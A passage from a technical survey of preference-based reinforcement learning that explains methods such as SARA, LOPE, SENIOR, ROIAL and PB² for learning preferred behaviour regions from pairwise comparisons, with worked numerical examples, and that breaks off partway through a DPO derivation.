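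The method is meant to teach an agent many different skills without including useless or dangerous ones. It fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, as PEBBLE does, and collects the visited states that pass the threshold. It then divides this region among the skills, rewards each skill for reaching its own part, and also uses the region to steer exploration. In a simulated room, the skills all led to the preferred corner, while an unrestricted method spread them across the whole room. That test used the true reward, so it shows the effect of a correct region but doesn't test whether comparisons can find one.

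The threshold trades variety against quality. When a simulated animal had to run backwards, its skills varied more in speed at $\beta = 0.5$ than at higher or lower thresholds. The features used to separate the skills also mattered. The animal learned to run backwards at several speeds when these features came from the reward model's last hidden layer, but learned nothing relevant when they were raw joint positions and velocities.

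This kind of region can wrongly include a state that passes the threshold only because the reward model overrates it. The other methods in the family build the region directly from the preferred clips.

### Sorting winners from losers

The simplest way to do this is to ignore which clips were compared with each other. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives every step of a winning clip a reward of +1 and every step of a losing clip −1. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards, without a reward model.

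They prove that these are the best-fitting rewards between −1 and 1 if no state and action appears twice in the data. Each step's reward can then vary independently, and the loss on a pair keeps falling as the preferred clip's total reward rises further above the other's. The best fit therefore gives 1 to every step in the preferred clip and −1 to every step in the other. With clips of 20 steps, the totals always differ by 40. If a step appears in several clips, it effectively gets the average of its labels.

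On nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, binary labels gave an average score of 65, compared with 56 for a standard reward model and 85 for the true reward. The standard model scored higher than binary labels on two of the nine. Xu and colleagues also found that, in datasets where clips recurred, binary labels gave much larger reward gaps between clips, which would give the policy a stronger learning signal.

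For language models, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), an earlier version of Sun, Shen and Ton's 2025 paper, proposes a similar method that can score new responses. They train a classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without giving the classifier the opponent, and use its score as the reward. If a response would win with probability $p$ against a random opponent, the ideal score is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, the classifier beat Bradley–Terry models when more than 10% of labels were wrong.

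### SARA: similarity to the preferred set

In that paper, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) introduce SARA, which summarises all the preferred clips in a single list of numbers and rewards the policy for resembling it. SARA works as follows:

1. It breaks up the labelled pairs and puts the winners in a preferred set and the losers in a non-preferred set. Both clips of a tie go into both sets.
2. A neural network turns each clip into a vector, which is a list of numbers describing it.
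3. SARA splits each set at random into two halves, and a second network turns each half into one vector. This gives two preferred vectors, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and two non-preferred ones, $n_1$ and $n_2$.
4. Training pulls vectors of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart. SARA draws new random halves for every pass through the data, so the networks can't rely on particular clips.
5. After training, SARA feeds in the whole preferred set to get one vector, $z^*$, which then stays fixed.
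6. The reward at step $t$ is the cosine similarity between $z^*$ and the vector $z_t$ for the trajectory so far:

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*)$$

Step 4 is an example of contrastive learning, which trains a network by telling it which items belong together. For $p_1$, the loss is

$$L(p_1) = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(p_1,p_2)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(p_1,p_2)/\tau} + e^{\cos(p_1,n_1)/\tau} + e^{\cos(p_1,n_2)/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes differences in similarity count for more. With $\tau = 1$, the loss is 0.74 if $p_1$ has a similarity of 0.8 to $p_2$ and 0.2 to each non-preferred vector. It falls to 0.24 if those similarities reach 1 and −1. They can't go any further, so the rewards can't inflate as Bradley–Terry scores do.

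The non-preferred clips help train the networks but aren't used to calculate the reward. Rajaram and colleagues tried subtracting similarity to the non-preferred set from the reward, but got the best results without this term.

A wrong label should do limited damage because it changes only one clip in a large set. Suppose good clips have the vector (1, 0), bad clips have (0, 1), and $z^*$ is the average of the preferred set. If 20% of that set are mislabelled bad clips, $z^*$ is (0.8, 0.2), which gives good behaviour a reward of 0.97 and bad behaviour 0.24. At 40%, the rewards are 0.83 and 0.55. Good behaviour still gets the higher reward, but the gap has shrunk from 0.73 to 0.28. The second network can improve on a plain average by giving less weight to clips that don't resemble the rest.

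Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA offline on D4RL, with 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task. They compared it with three methods: the Preference Transformer, a Bradley–Terry model that evaluates each clip as a sequence; a version of the Preference Transformer that drops up to 30% of pairs as suspicious; and DPPO, which trains the policy without a reward model. The table gives average scores over four locomotion and two kitchen tasks.

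| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | With suspicious pairs dropped | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA has little advantage with the original labels, but it holds steady when up to 20% of them are flipped. At 40%, every method's average is lower than with the original labels. SARA loses the least, about 7 points, though its results vary widely by task. It keeps its full score on the two locomotion datasets that include expert behaviour and comes last on one of the kitchen tasks.

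Across all 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA's advantage over each rival is statistically significant. The test probably overstates the evidence, because the 24 results come from only six tasks.

SARA's rewards also had a higher correlation with the true reward in all 24 cases, but this did not always give a better policy. On one hopping dataset, the Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the true reward and its policy scored 90, while SARA's rewards had a correlation of 0.55 and its policy scored 80. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry rewards can work better than the true reward when the data contain many expert clips. A simpler explanation is that a policy can do well on such data with almost any reward, as Li and colleagues found for the same robot.

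To test whether encoding whole sets matters, Rajaram and colleagues applied contrastive learning to single clips and then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the resulting vectors. With 20% of labels flipped, this version scored 64 on a hopping dataset and 57 on a walking dataset, compared with 83 and 76 for SARA. On the two datasets with expert behaviour, it did about as well as SARA. This version differs from SARA in both the encoding and the reward, so the results don't show which one makes SARA robust.

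### LOPE: matching the best trajectories so far

SARA's region stays fixed during policy training. LOPE, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, developed for tasks with sparse rewards, updates its region as the agent improves. It keeps the eight best trajectories so far and repeats four steps:

1. The agent collects new trajectories.
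2. An ordinary update raises the reward from the environment, if the agent has found any.
3. A guidance update moves the policy towards the eight stored trajectories.
4. A labeller compares each new trajectory with the stored ones, and the best eight remain.

LOPE measures the distance between two trajectories by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the states they visit. Let $x$ and $x'$ be random states from one trajectory, and $y$ and $y'$ random states from the other. A kernel $k$ measures how similar two states are. Then

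$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \text{avg } k(x,x') - 2\,\text{avg } k(x,y) + \text{avg } k(y,y')$$

The distance is 0 when the two trajectories visit the same states equally often, and it grows as the trajectories become less similar. For example, if the states are positions along a corridor and the kernel is $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2}$, a trajectory that visits positions 0 and 1 has a squared distance of 0.49 from one that visits 1 and 2, and 1.37 from one that visits 5 and 6.

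Unlike KL divergence, MMD stays finite when two trajectories have no states in common. But with this kernel, the distance to positions 50 and 51 is also 1.37, so the policy gets almost no signal about which way to move. A wider kernel would fix that. MMD also ignores order, so a trajectory and its reverse have a distance of 0 unless the state records what has already happened.

In the guidance update, LOPE assigns each state-action pair the average distance between the stored set and the trajectories that contain the pair. A standard policy-gradient algorithm then lowers this average, so the update doesn't need a reward model. A trust region keeps the policy change in each of the two updates within a KL divergence of $\delta$.

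Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in average return $J$ after both updates:

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; H\Delta - \gamma H^2\big(2D\,\epsilon_b + \epsilon_k\sqrt{2\delta}\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better the stored trajectories' actions are than the policy's, $D$ is the largest KL divergence between the new policy and the stored behaviour, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$. The two $\epsilon$ terms are the largest advantages of any action under the stored behaviour and the old policy. (The published condition on $\Delta$ averages over the policy's own actions, whose average advantage is always 0, so it presumably means the stored behaviour's actions.)

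The guidance contributes the first term, but the second can outweigh it, so the bound doesn't ensure that the policy improves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\Delta = 0.1$, $D = \delta = 0.01$ and both $\epsilon$ terms equal to 1, the first term adds 10 and the second subtracts about 1,600. The first term also disappears once the policy is as good as the stored trajectories.

The experiments are more encouraging. In one task, an agent in a 26-by-36 grid had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and it was rewarded only for reaching the treasure. Over ten runs, LOPE learned the task faster than six other methods. It never found the treasure without the guidance update, and without the ordinary update it still found the treasure but learned slowly. LOPE also learned fastest in a maze where a four-legged robot first had to learn to walk, and where PEBBLE never received a positive reward.

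A fixed rule ranked the trajectories in these tests. In the grid, it ranked a trajectory higher if the agent picked up the key, opened the door or entered the treasure room, or if it came closer to the goal in fewer steps. The labels therefore contained information about intermediate progress that the sparse reward left out. People could often provide the same information, but they would make mistakes, and LOPE did best when all the labels were correct.

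LOPE also needs many comparisons. With 20 new trajectories per round, comparing each with all eight stored ones takes 160 answers. Wang and colleagues reduce the number of new trajectories as training progresses. Because the stored trajectories are already in order, a binary search could place each new one with at most four answers.

### When the winner is also bad

Suppose four clips have true qualities of 1, 2, 9 and 10, and a person prefers the 2 to the 1 and the 10 to the 9. Sorting the clips into winners and losers puts the 2 inside the preferred region and the 9 outside it. A policy trained on binary rewards then learns to behave more like the 2 than the 9, even though every label is correct.

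These two comparisons don't link the pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model may also rank the 2 above the 9. But its loss allows either order, and shared features can lead it to the right one. Sorting always gives the wrong order here because it treats a clip as good just for being better than the other clip in its pair.

Random pairing makes the problem smaller. Suppose ten clips have qualities from 1 to 10. The clip of quality 9 beats a random opponent 89% of the time, and the clip of quality 2 does so 11% of the time. The ideal scores for Sun and colleagues' classifier are 2.1 and −2.1 respectively. With only one comparison per clip, the classifier must estimate these probabilities by pooling similar clips. Even if people compare all 45 pairs without mistakes, 22% of the winners come from the worse half of the clips. For a method that sorts, this is much like having 22% of labels wrong, and more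 careful labelling wouldn't help.

Xu and colleagues drew their pairs at random, so their good results don't show that sorting is safe in general. When labelling continues during training, early pairs tend to contain two poor clips and later pairs two good ones. Early winners then enter the region and later losers don't, even if the losers are far better. A similar problem arises with language models when people compare two bad answers to a hard prompt and two good answers to an easy one. Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing answers to different prompts. They prove that under certain assumptions this makes labels more accurate, because the gaps in quality tend to be larger. Each answer is also compared with a wider range of other answers.

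The methods above treat the four clips differently:

| Method | Clip of quality 2 | Clip of quality 9 | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | Rewarded | Penalised | Only if clips recur in other pairs |
| SARA | In the preferred set | In the non-preferred set | Partial, if most preferred clips are good |
| Threshold on a learned reward | Usually outside | Usually inside | Depends on shared features |
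| LOPE | Leaves when eight better ones exist | Stays while among the best eight | Direct comparison with the stored set |

SARA protects against bad pairs by looking for what most preferred clips have in common. In one dataset, it placed some preferred clips with low true reward far from $z^*$. Some of these may have been winners of bad pairs. But if half of the pairs are bad, there is no good majority to find, and SARA has already discarded the rankings.

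LOPE has the strongest protection, since people must prefer a trajectory to stored ones before it enters the set. Ranked lists, such as LiRE's, could provide the same protection if developers built the region only from the top of the list.

### The distribution behind the choices

A region can also be a matter of degree. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$, which gives every possible response a probability, and chooses A over B with probability

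$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A) + p^*(B)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $p^*$ in place of $e^r$. They prove that the standard loss is lowest when $e^{\hat r}$ is proportional to $p^*$. For example, if $p^*$ assigns three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the annotator prefers the first to the second 67% of the time and the second to the third 75% of the time. The fitted rewards then differ by 0.69 between the first and second responses and by 1.10 between the second and third. Raising $e$ to each reward and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives 60%, 30% and 10% again.

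An ordinary reward model therefore already defines a distribution of preferred behaviour, which is densest where the reward is highest. A policy that maximises the reward always gives the first response, while one that matches the distribution gives all three in those proportions.

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a paper on image generation, shows which reward makes a policy trained with a KL penalty match the target probabilities. To calculate it, divide a response's target probability by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and multiply by the strength of the penalty. If the target probabilities of the three responses are 60%, 30% and 10%, the starting policy gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and the strength is 1, the rewards are 1.10, 0 and −1.61. A response that the starting policy already gives often enough gets no positive reward, however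 close it is to the behaviour people preferred.

In practice, a classifier has to estimate this ratio from examples, and it may tell the two groups apart by irrelevant details. The paper therefore restricts the classifier to features from a pretrained network. SARA's networks could also rely on irrelevant details, particularly with few labels.

The proof by Dumoulin and colleagues also shows when a region is a sound target. Every pair must have some chance of being compared, which is not the case in the example with 2 and 9. There must also be many comparisons. Dumoulin and colleagues used 32,768 simulated choices to recover a distribution with two peaks over a single number between −10 and 10.

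All the choices must also come from one distribution. In another of their simulations, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the reward model scores lukewarm coffee highest, although neither annotator likes it best. If the first annotator's distribution is 80% iced, 19% lukewarm and 1% hot, and the second's is the reverse, the first chooses lukewarm over iced 19% of the time and the second does so 95% of the time, an average of 57%. Lukewarm beats hot coffee just as often, so it gets the highest reward.

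The same thing happened with a language model. When one simulated annotator preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. So a region can have two separate parts, as long as the labels come from one consistent set of preferences. Yuan and colleagues reduce the averaging by using several reward experts, but SARA uses a single vector, so it would place the target between two groups. Rajaram and colleagues suggest using separate preferred sets, such as "fast" and "slow", but have not tested this.

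High density can also be misleading for text, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 0.001, and twenty give about 0.000001. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated choices using the probabilities from a model trained to write long sentences, and the simulated choices favoured short sentences over long ones 97% of the time. After they corrected for length, this fell to 5%. If real people don't choose by the probability of the whole text, developers need a corrected formula.

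A region can indicate the best policy if the labeller is close to an expert and the dataset is large. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that, under these conditions, the states that the best policy visits stand out by how much more often they appear in preferred trajectories than in rejected ones. Neither condition is likely to hold when a few hundred answers come from contractors.

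### Going beyond the best behaviour seen

A reward for closeness is highest for behaviour like that in the preferred clips. If those clips show a robot walking at 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, walking at 2 metres per second earns less, even if people would prefer it. Giving unfamiliar behaviour less reward protects against strange behaviour, but it also discourages improvements beyond what the clips show.

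A fixed region may even keep the policy below the best behaviour seen. If ten clips have qualities from 1 to 10 and all 45 pairs are compared, the winners' quality averages 7.3 across the comparisons, so a policy trained towards the middle of the winners would have a target well below the best clip. Keeping only the top few clips, as LOPE does, raises the target but leaves fewer examples to define it.

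The policy can still do better than any single clip by combining parts of several. If one preferred clip shows a quick reach and a clumsy grip, and another a slow reach and a firm grip, reinforcement learning may find a quick reach followed by a firm grip. Plain imitation learns to copy the recorded actions in each situation, whereas a closeness reward lets the policy choose other actions that lead to similar behaviour. The losing clips help show which similarities matter. A closeness reward also doesn't need expert demonstrations, because people only have to recognise the better of two attempts. SARA's main tests didn't include a policy that imitates the preferred clips, so they don't show how much these differences help.

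LOPE's tests included self-imitation, in which an agent copies its own past successes. In the four-legged robot's maze, self-imitation could not begin because the agent found no reward and so had no successes to copy. LOPE could still rank the failed runs, since a run that reached the first corner was better than one that didn't.

Updating the region also lets an agent rewarded for closeness improve beyond the best behaviour seen at the start. Suppose new trajectories vary around the current region with a standard deviation of 1 in quality, and people pick the best of ten each round. The region then improves by about 1.5 per round, as long as the agent keeps producing varied behaviour and people can tell which is better. In LOPE's running and hopping tasks, the agent gradually approached the performance of one trained on the full true reward.

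LOPE also used the environment's reward, which can be higher for a better trajectory before anyone has seen one like it. SARA can be combined with a task reward in the same way. Without a task reward or new comparisons, nothing rewards a policy for leaving the preferred region once it has reached it.

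## Using a preferred region to direct exploration and questions

Other methods keep an ordinary learned reward and use a preferred region only as a guide, rather than rewarding closeness to it. SENIOR uses one to decide where a robot explores, and ROIAL uses one to decide which settings a person tries out. If the region is wrong, the robot wastes time or the person answers less useful questions, but the learned reward still determines which behaviour counts as best.

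### SENIOR: a bonus for preferred but unfamiliar places

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, estimate two densities at each position $p$ of a robot arm's gripper. The first, $\hat f_P$, is high where positions from the labelled clips are common. The second, $\hat f_E$, is high where the robot has already spent much of its time. Both come from kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve $K$ of width $h$ on each of $n$ sampled positions and averages the curves:

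$$\hat f(p) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\Big(\frac{p-p_i}{h}\Big)$$

SENIOR divides the first density by the second, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, and adds it to the learned reward $\hat r$ with a weight that shrinks during training:

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_P(p)}{\hat f_E(p)} \qquad\quad r_{\text{bonus}}(p) = \frac{g(p)-g_{\min}}{g_{\max}-g_{\min}} \qquad\quad r_{\text{total}} = \hat r + 0.1\,(1-\rho)^t\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

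Suppose the robot has to turn a door lock:

| Gripper position | $\hat f_P$ | $\hat f_E$ | Ratio | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the lock, often preferred and rarely visited | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 1 |
| Beside the door | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.11 |
| In a corner, rarely preferred and often visited | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0 |

At the start of training, being at the lock adds 0.1 to the reward, a small bonus given that the learned reward lies between −1 and 1. As the robot visits the lock more often, $\hat f_E$ rises there and the ratio falls. The weight also decays. With $\rho = 0.001$, it halves each time $t$ grows by about 690, so the policy ends up optimizing the learned reward alone.

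The rescaling makes the bonus sensitive to unusual positions. If the robot passes through a position with a ratio of 100 even once, the bonus at the lock drops from 1 to 0.08.

It is also unclear how well $\hat f_P$ measures preference. It is estimated from the labelled pairs, and the published description doesn't mention leaving out the losing clips. If losing and winning clips count equally, the density shows which positions people have judged, not which ones they liked.

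### Clips that are easy to tell apart

To choose its questions, SENIOR draws random pairs of clips, keeps the 30% with the most movement, and asks about the pairs whose two clips differ most in the direction the gripper moves. This rule doesn't use the density ratio.

To measure movement, it estimates how densely each clip's positions are packed, adds up the densities over both clips and takes the inverse. For a three-step clip in one dimension with $h = 1$, the densities add up to 1.20 if the gripper stays still and 0.40 if it moves far at every step. A pair of still clips therefore scores 0.42, and a pair of moving ones scores 1.25.

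To compare the direction of movement in two clips, the method finds the line along which each clip's positions vary most and calculates the cosine similarity between the two lines. But a line has no inherent forward direction, so the sign of the result is arbitrary. A gripper moving left and one moving right vary along the same line, and their similarity can be either 1 or −1. Unless the code fixes the sign, the rule can also treat two identical movements as opposites.

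### How well SENIOR works

Ni and colleagues added SENIOR to PEBBLE and to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well it trains the Q-function. They tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks. They used 1,000 labels each for opening a door and unlocking a door, and 250 each for locking a door, pressing a handle, opening a window and closing a window. QPA, a rival method, draws its questions from the policy's recent behaviour. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks.

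| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with RUNE | 59% | 70% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

These are large gains, though each result comes from five runs and uses the best of three decay rates. On the door-locking task, MRN with SENIOR reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

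Removing either the exploration bonus or the query rule made learning less efficient, but both versions still beat MRN. The query rule helped more on the door-locking task, and the bonus helped more on the handle-pressing task. After 200,000 steps on the door-locking task, the robot trained with the bonus was concentrating on the area around the lock, while the robot trained with RUNE, which rewards disagreement between reward models, was not.

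A perfect simulated teacher supplied the labels, so these tests can't show whether people find SENIOR's questions easier to answer. The query rule must have helped for some other reason, perhaps because clips with more movement reveal more about the task. Performance still fell sharply when 10% of the labels were wrong.

Ni and colleagues also trained policies in simulation for four tasks and ran the best one from each method 20 times on a real robot arm.

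| Task | MRN with SENIOR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 85% | 55% |
| Close a door | 100% | 100% |
| Open a box | 90% | 55% |
| Close a box | 60% | 35% |

### ROIAL: asking only about acceptable settings

*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) learns which gaits people like when walking in Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton for the lower body. A bad question can be unpleasant for the person, because answering means walking with the gait being tested. Four settings define a gait: step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. There is no policy to train, because each trial tests one fixed combination of settings. The aim is to map how much a person likes every acceptable gait, not just to find the best one.

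ROIAL models this liking, or utility, with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which here gives each gait an estimated utility $\hat f$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. It assumes that similar gaits have similar utilities. Before any answers, the correlation between two gaits at distance $\delta$ is

$$e^{-\delta^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

where $\ell$ is a chosen length scale. The correlation is 0.88 at half a length scale and 0.01 at three. An answer about one gait therefore tells the model a lot about its neighbours and almost nothing about distant gaits.

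After each trial, the person rates the gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and can also compare it with the previous one. A "very bad" gait is so unsafe or uncomfortable that the person never wants to repeat it. The ratings are needed to draw a boundary because comparisons leave the constant in the utility undetermined, so they can show that one gait is better than another but not whether either is acceptable.

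ROIAL keeps a gait in its region of interest if

$$\hat f(a) + \lambda\,\hat\sigma(a) > b_1$$

where $b_1$ is the utility that separates "very bad" from "bad", which the researchers fix in advance. A positive $\lambda$ lets uncertain gaits in, and a negative one keeps them out. With $b_1 = 0$, for example:

| Gait | $\hat f$ | $\hat\sigma$ | $\lambda = 0.45$ | $\lambda = -0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
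| Probably good, well known | 0.5 | 0.2 | In | In |
| Probably acceptable, uncertain | 0.2 | 1.0 | In | Out |
| Probably very bad, uncertain | −0.3 | 1.0 | In | Out |
| Very bad, well known | −0.8 | 0.2 | Out | Out |

Within the region, ROIAL chooses the gait whose rating and comparison should give the most information about the utilities. To save computation, it considers only a random subset of gaits each time.

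### Simulations and human trials

In simulations on 50 artificial utility functions, lower values of $\lambda$ led to fewer trials of very bad settings. At $\lambda = -0.45$, ROIAL predicted comparisons inside the true region about as well as with no restriction, and predicted ratings slightly better. Noisier answers slowed learning.

Li and colleagues used $\lambda = +0.45$ in the human trials, a less cautious setting than the one that did well in simulation. Three people without disabilities each tried 40 of the 1,750 possible gaits. ROIAL learned from the first 30 and predicted the ratings of the last 10.

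Most predictions were within one category of the person's rating. This is a lenient test with four categories, since always predicting "neutral" is wrong by more than one category only when the person answers "very bad". For the participants' comfort, the last 10 trials also left out gaits that ROIAL predicted to be very bad, so they don't show how many acceptable gaits the boundary excluded.

The maps still showed some differences between people. All three disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Pelvic pitch seemed to matter most to the person who had never used the exoskeleton, while step duration and pelvic roll seemed to matter most to the other two. Li and colleagues note that the ratings were very noisy and that firm conclusions would require more trials, including with people who have paraplegia.

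### Later uses of the region

*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolbox that includes ROIAL and methods that search for the best setting. One of these methods, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible utility function at random and tries the setting that is best under it. In the paper's simulations, ROIAL spread its questions fairly evenly over the acceptable settings, whereas Thompson sampling concentrated on the best ones.

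In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) applied Thompson sampling only inside ROIAL's preferred region. Over 50 simulated runs, this reduced the number of unsafe trials with little effect on how close the method came to the best setting. They then used the method to tune four controller settings for a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. The robot tried three combinations of settings per round, for 30 rounds in simulation, seven indoors and three outdoors. Settings calculated for the worst case were safe but left the robot unable to make progress. With the preferred settings, it walked between the obstacles with only minor safety violations in simulation.

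*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) avoids a fixed threshold by letting people flag a trial as a "crash", which can be either a physical failure or a result they strongly dislike. The method then adds artificial comparisons in which every crashed trial loses to every successful one, so two crashes and five successes give ten comparisons. These lower the estimated utility of settings near the crashes. The method cut crashes by 63% on artificial functions, and the researchers also used it on three real robots, including a quadcopter that learned backflips.

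### Setting and moving the boundary

SENIOR and ROIAL define and update their regions differently:

| | SENIOR | ROIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Region covers | Gripper positions | Complete gaits, described by four settings |
| Boundary | None; the bonus varies gradually | A fixed utility threshold, adjusted for uncertainty |
| New labels | Change the density of labelled positions | Change the estimated utilities and their uncertainty |
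| Without new labels | Still changes as the robot explores | Stays the same, apart from random subsets |
| Outside the region | The robot can go there but gets little bonus | The person isn't asked to try it |

ROIAL uses a fixed threshold to define its region, but a gait can enter or leave the region when answers about similar gaits change that gait's estimated value. A fixed threshold suits a boundary that excludes unsafe or uncomfortable gaits, because that boundary doesn't depend on how good the best gait is.

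If the aim is to find the best setting, the threshold can rise as better ones turn up. BALLET, which Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Regions of Interest for Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Level-Set Estimation*, calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each setting. It drops a setting only if its optimistic estimate is below the highest pessimistic estimate of any setting. Suppose the estimates lie two standard deviations either side of the mean, and the setting with the highest pessimistic estimate has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so that estimate is 1.4. BALLET keeps a setting with a mean of 0.5 if its standard deviation is 0.6, because its optimistic estimate is 1.7, but drops it if its standard deviation is 0.3, because its optimistic estimate is then only 1.1. The remaining region should contain the best setting with high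 probability, provided the model's uncertainty is accurate. BALLET learns from numerical scores, so this result doesn't carry over directly to comparisons.

The right boundary may also depend on conditions such as walking speed. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, reanalysed data from nine healthy adults and found that preferences tended to be more alike under similar conditions. With five trials per condition, sharing answers between conditions raised the estimates' average correlation with maps fitted to all the data from 0.64 to 0.72 for ankle assistance, and from 0.48 to 0.53 for elbow assistance. In simulations where preferences had little in common between conditions, sharing made the estimates worse. Developers should therefore be cautious about using a region learned at one speed to exclude settings at another.

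### Too many dimensions

Density estimates need nearby examples, and these become scarce as the number of dimensions grows. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over a unit cube, a box with sides of 0.2 contains on average 8 of them in three dimensions, 0.3 in five and 0.0001 in ten. SENIOR uses samples of up to 1,000 points, so it could not reliably estimate densities over a robot's full state, which may include dozens of joint angles, speeds and object positions.

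Using only the gripper's position avoids this problem but discards information. The gripper can be in the same place just before and just after it turns a door's lock, so both states get the same bonus. Ni and colleagues did not test densities over more of the state.

Gaussian processes have a similar difficulty. With ten values per setting, four settings give 10,000 combinations and ten settings give 10 billion. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, tested methods that search around a promising point and move as new comparisons arrive. One also resizes its search region. These local methods were especially effective on problems with many settings and steep peaks, while methods that search everywhere remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer settings. The local methods could avoid more poor trials when they started in a good region, but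 a few early comparisons may not be enough to find one.

### Narrowing too early

Early labels can put the region in the wrong place, and the region then affects later labels. Suppose a robot's first clips all show it pushing a door near the hinge, and people prefer the harder pushes. SENIOR's density of labelled positions is then high near the hinge and almost zero at the handle. The ratio at the handle is also almost zero, even though the robot has hardly been there, so the bonus sends the robot back to the hinge. The bonus weakens as the robot spends more time there, and its decay limits the damage, but neither directs the robot to the handle.

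A cautious boundary can have the same effect. Cosner and colleagues set the threshold to 0 and $\lambda$ to −0.5, and their model starts with an estimated utility of 0 everywhere. A setting unlike any the robot has tried therefore falls below the threshold and is excluded until good results from similar settings raise its estimate. If a band of bad settings separates two good areas, the search may never reach the second one. ROIAL's positive $\lambda$ in the human trials made this less likely, but exposed people to more gaits they might dislike.

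The simulations of ROIAL and its safety-aware successor only partly test this risk. They show that leaving out part of the space can be done without hurting accuracy. But the artificial functions came from Gaussian processes, the same kind of model the methods use, so the assumption that similar settings have similar utilities was largely correct. The SENIOR experiments didn't test the effect of misleading early labels.

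In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) demonstrate the problem using QPA, which also concentrates on a narrow range of behaviour. In a simple navigation task, the first four labels led the reward model to favour the upper left, although the best area was elsewhere. QPA was still stuck in the upper left after 20 labels.

PB² found a way out by training three agents on the same learned reward. One agent only pursues that reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest, as long as they earn at least 90% of the first agent's learned reward:

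$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda_{\text{div}} \ln q(i \mid s)$$

Here $q(i \mid s)$ is a classifier's probability that agent $i$ produced state $s$. If all three agents visit a state equally often, the logarithm is −1.10. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to one agent, the logarithm for that agent is −0.11, so each agent does better by visiting states that the others rarely visit. The table shows average true returns over five runs in a maze.

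| Labels | PB² | QPA | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 31 | 36 |
| 12 | 85 | 64 | 58 |
| 16 | 132 | 116 | 66 |
| 20 | 146 | 111 | 90 |

PB² did worst with eight labels and best with 12 or more, although results varied widely between runs. On locomotion tasks, Driss and colleagues tried giving each agent its own reward model without the diversity bonus. This variant performed much like QPA, probably because the reward models had learned nearly the same thing.

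Developers can check for narrowing by asking a few questions about behavior outside the preferred region. In simulation, this only requires more labels, but with an exoskeleton, someone has to walk in a gait that may feel unsafe.

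## Learning a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model

Most of the methods described so far learn a score for behaviour and then train a policy to raise it, though LOPE instead moves the policy directly towards stored trajectories. If many errors come from the reward model, developers might do better to train the policy on the comparisons themselves. This is simpler and takes less computation, but it adds no information to the labels. Where the labels don't show which behaviour is better, the policy can be wrong just as a reward model can.

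### From a loss on rewards to a loss on the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy for a reward $r$ under the usual KL penalty, whose strength is $\beta$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But we can rearrange the formula to give the reward:

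$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

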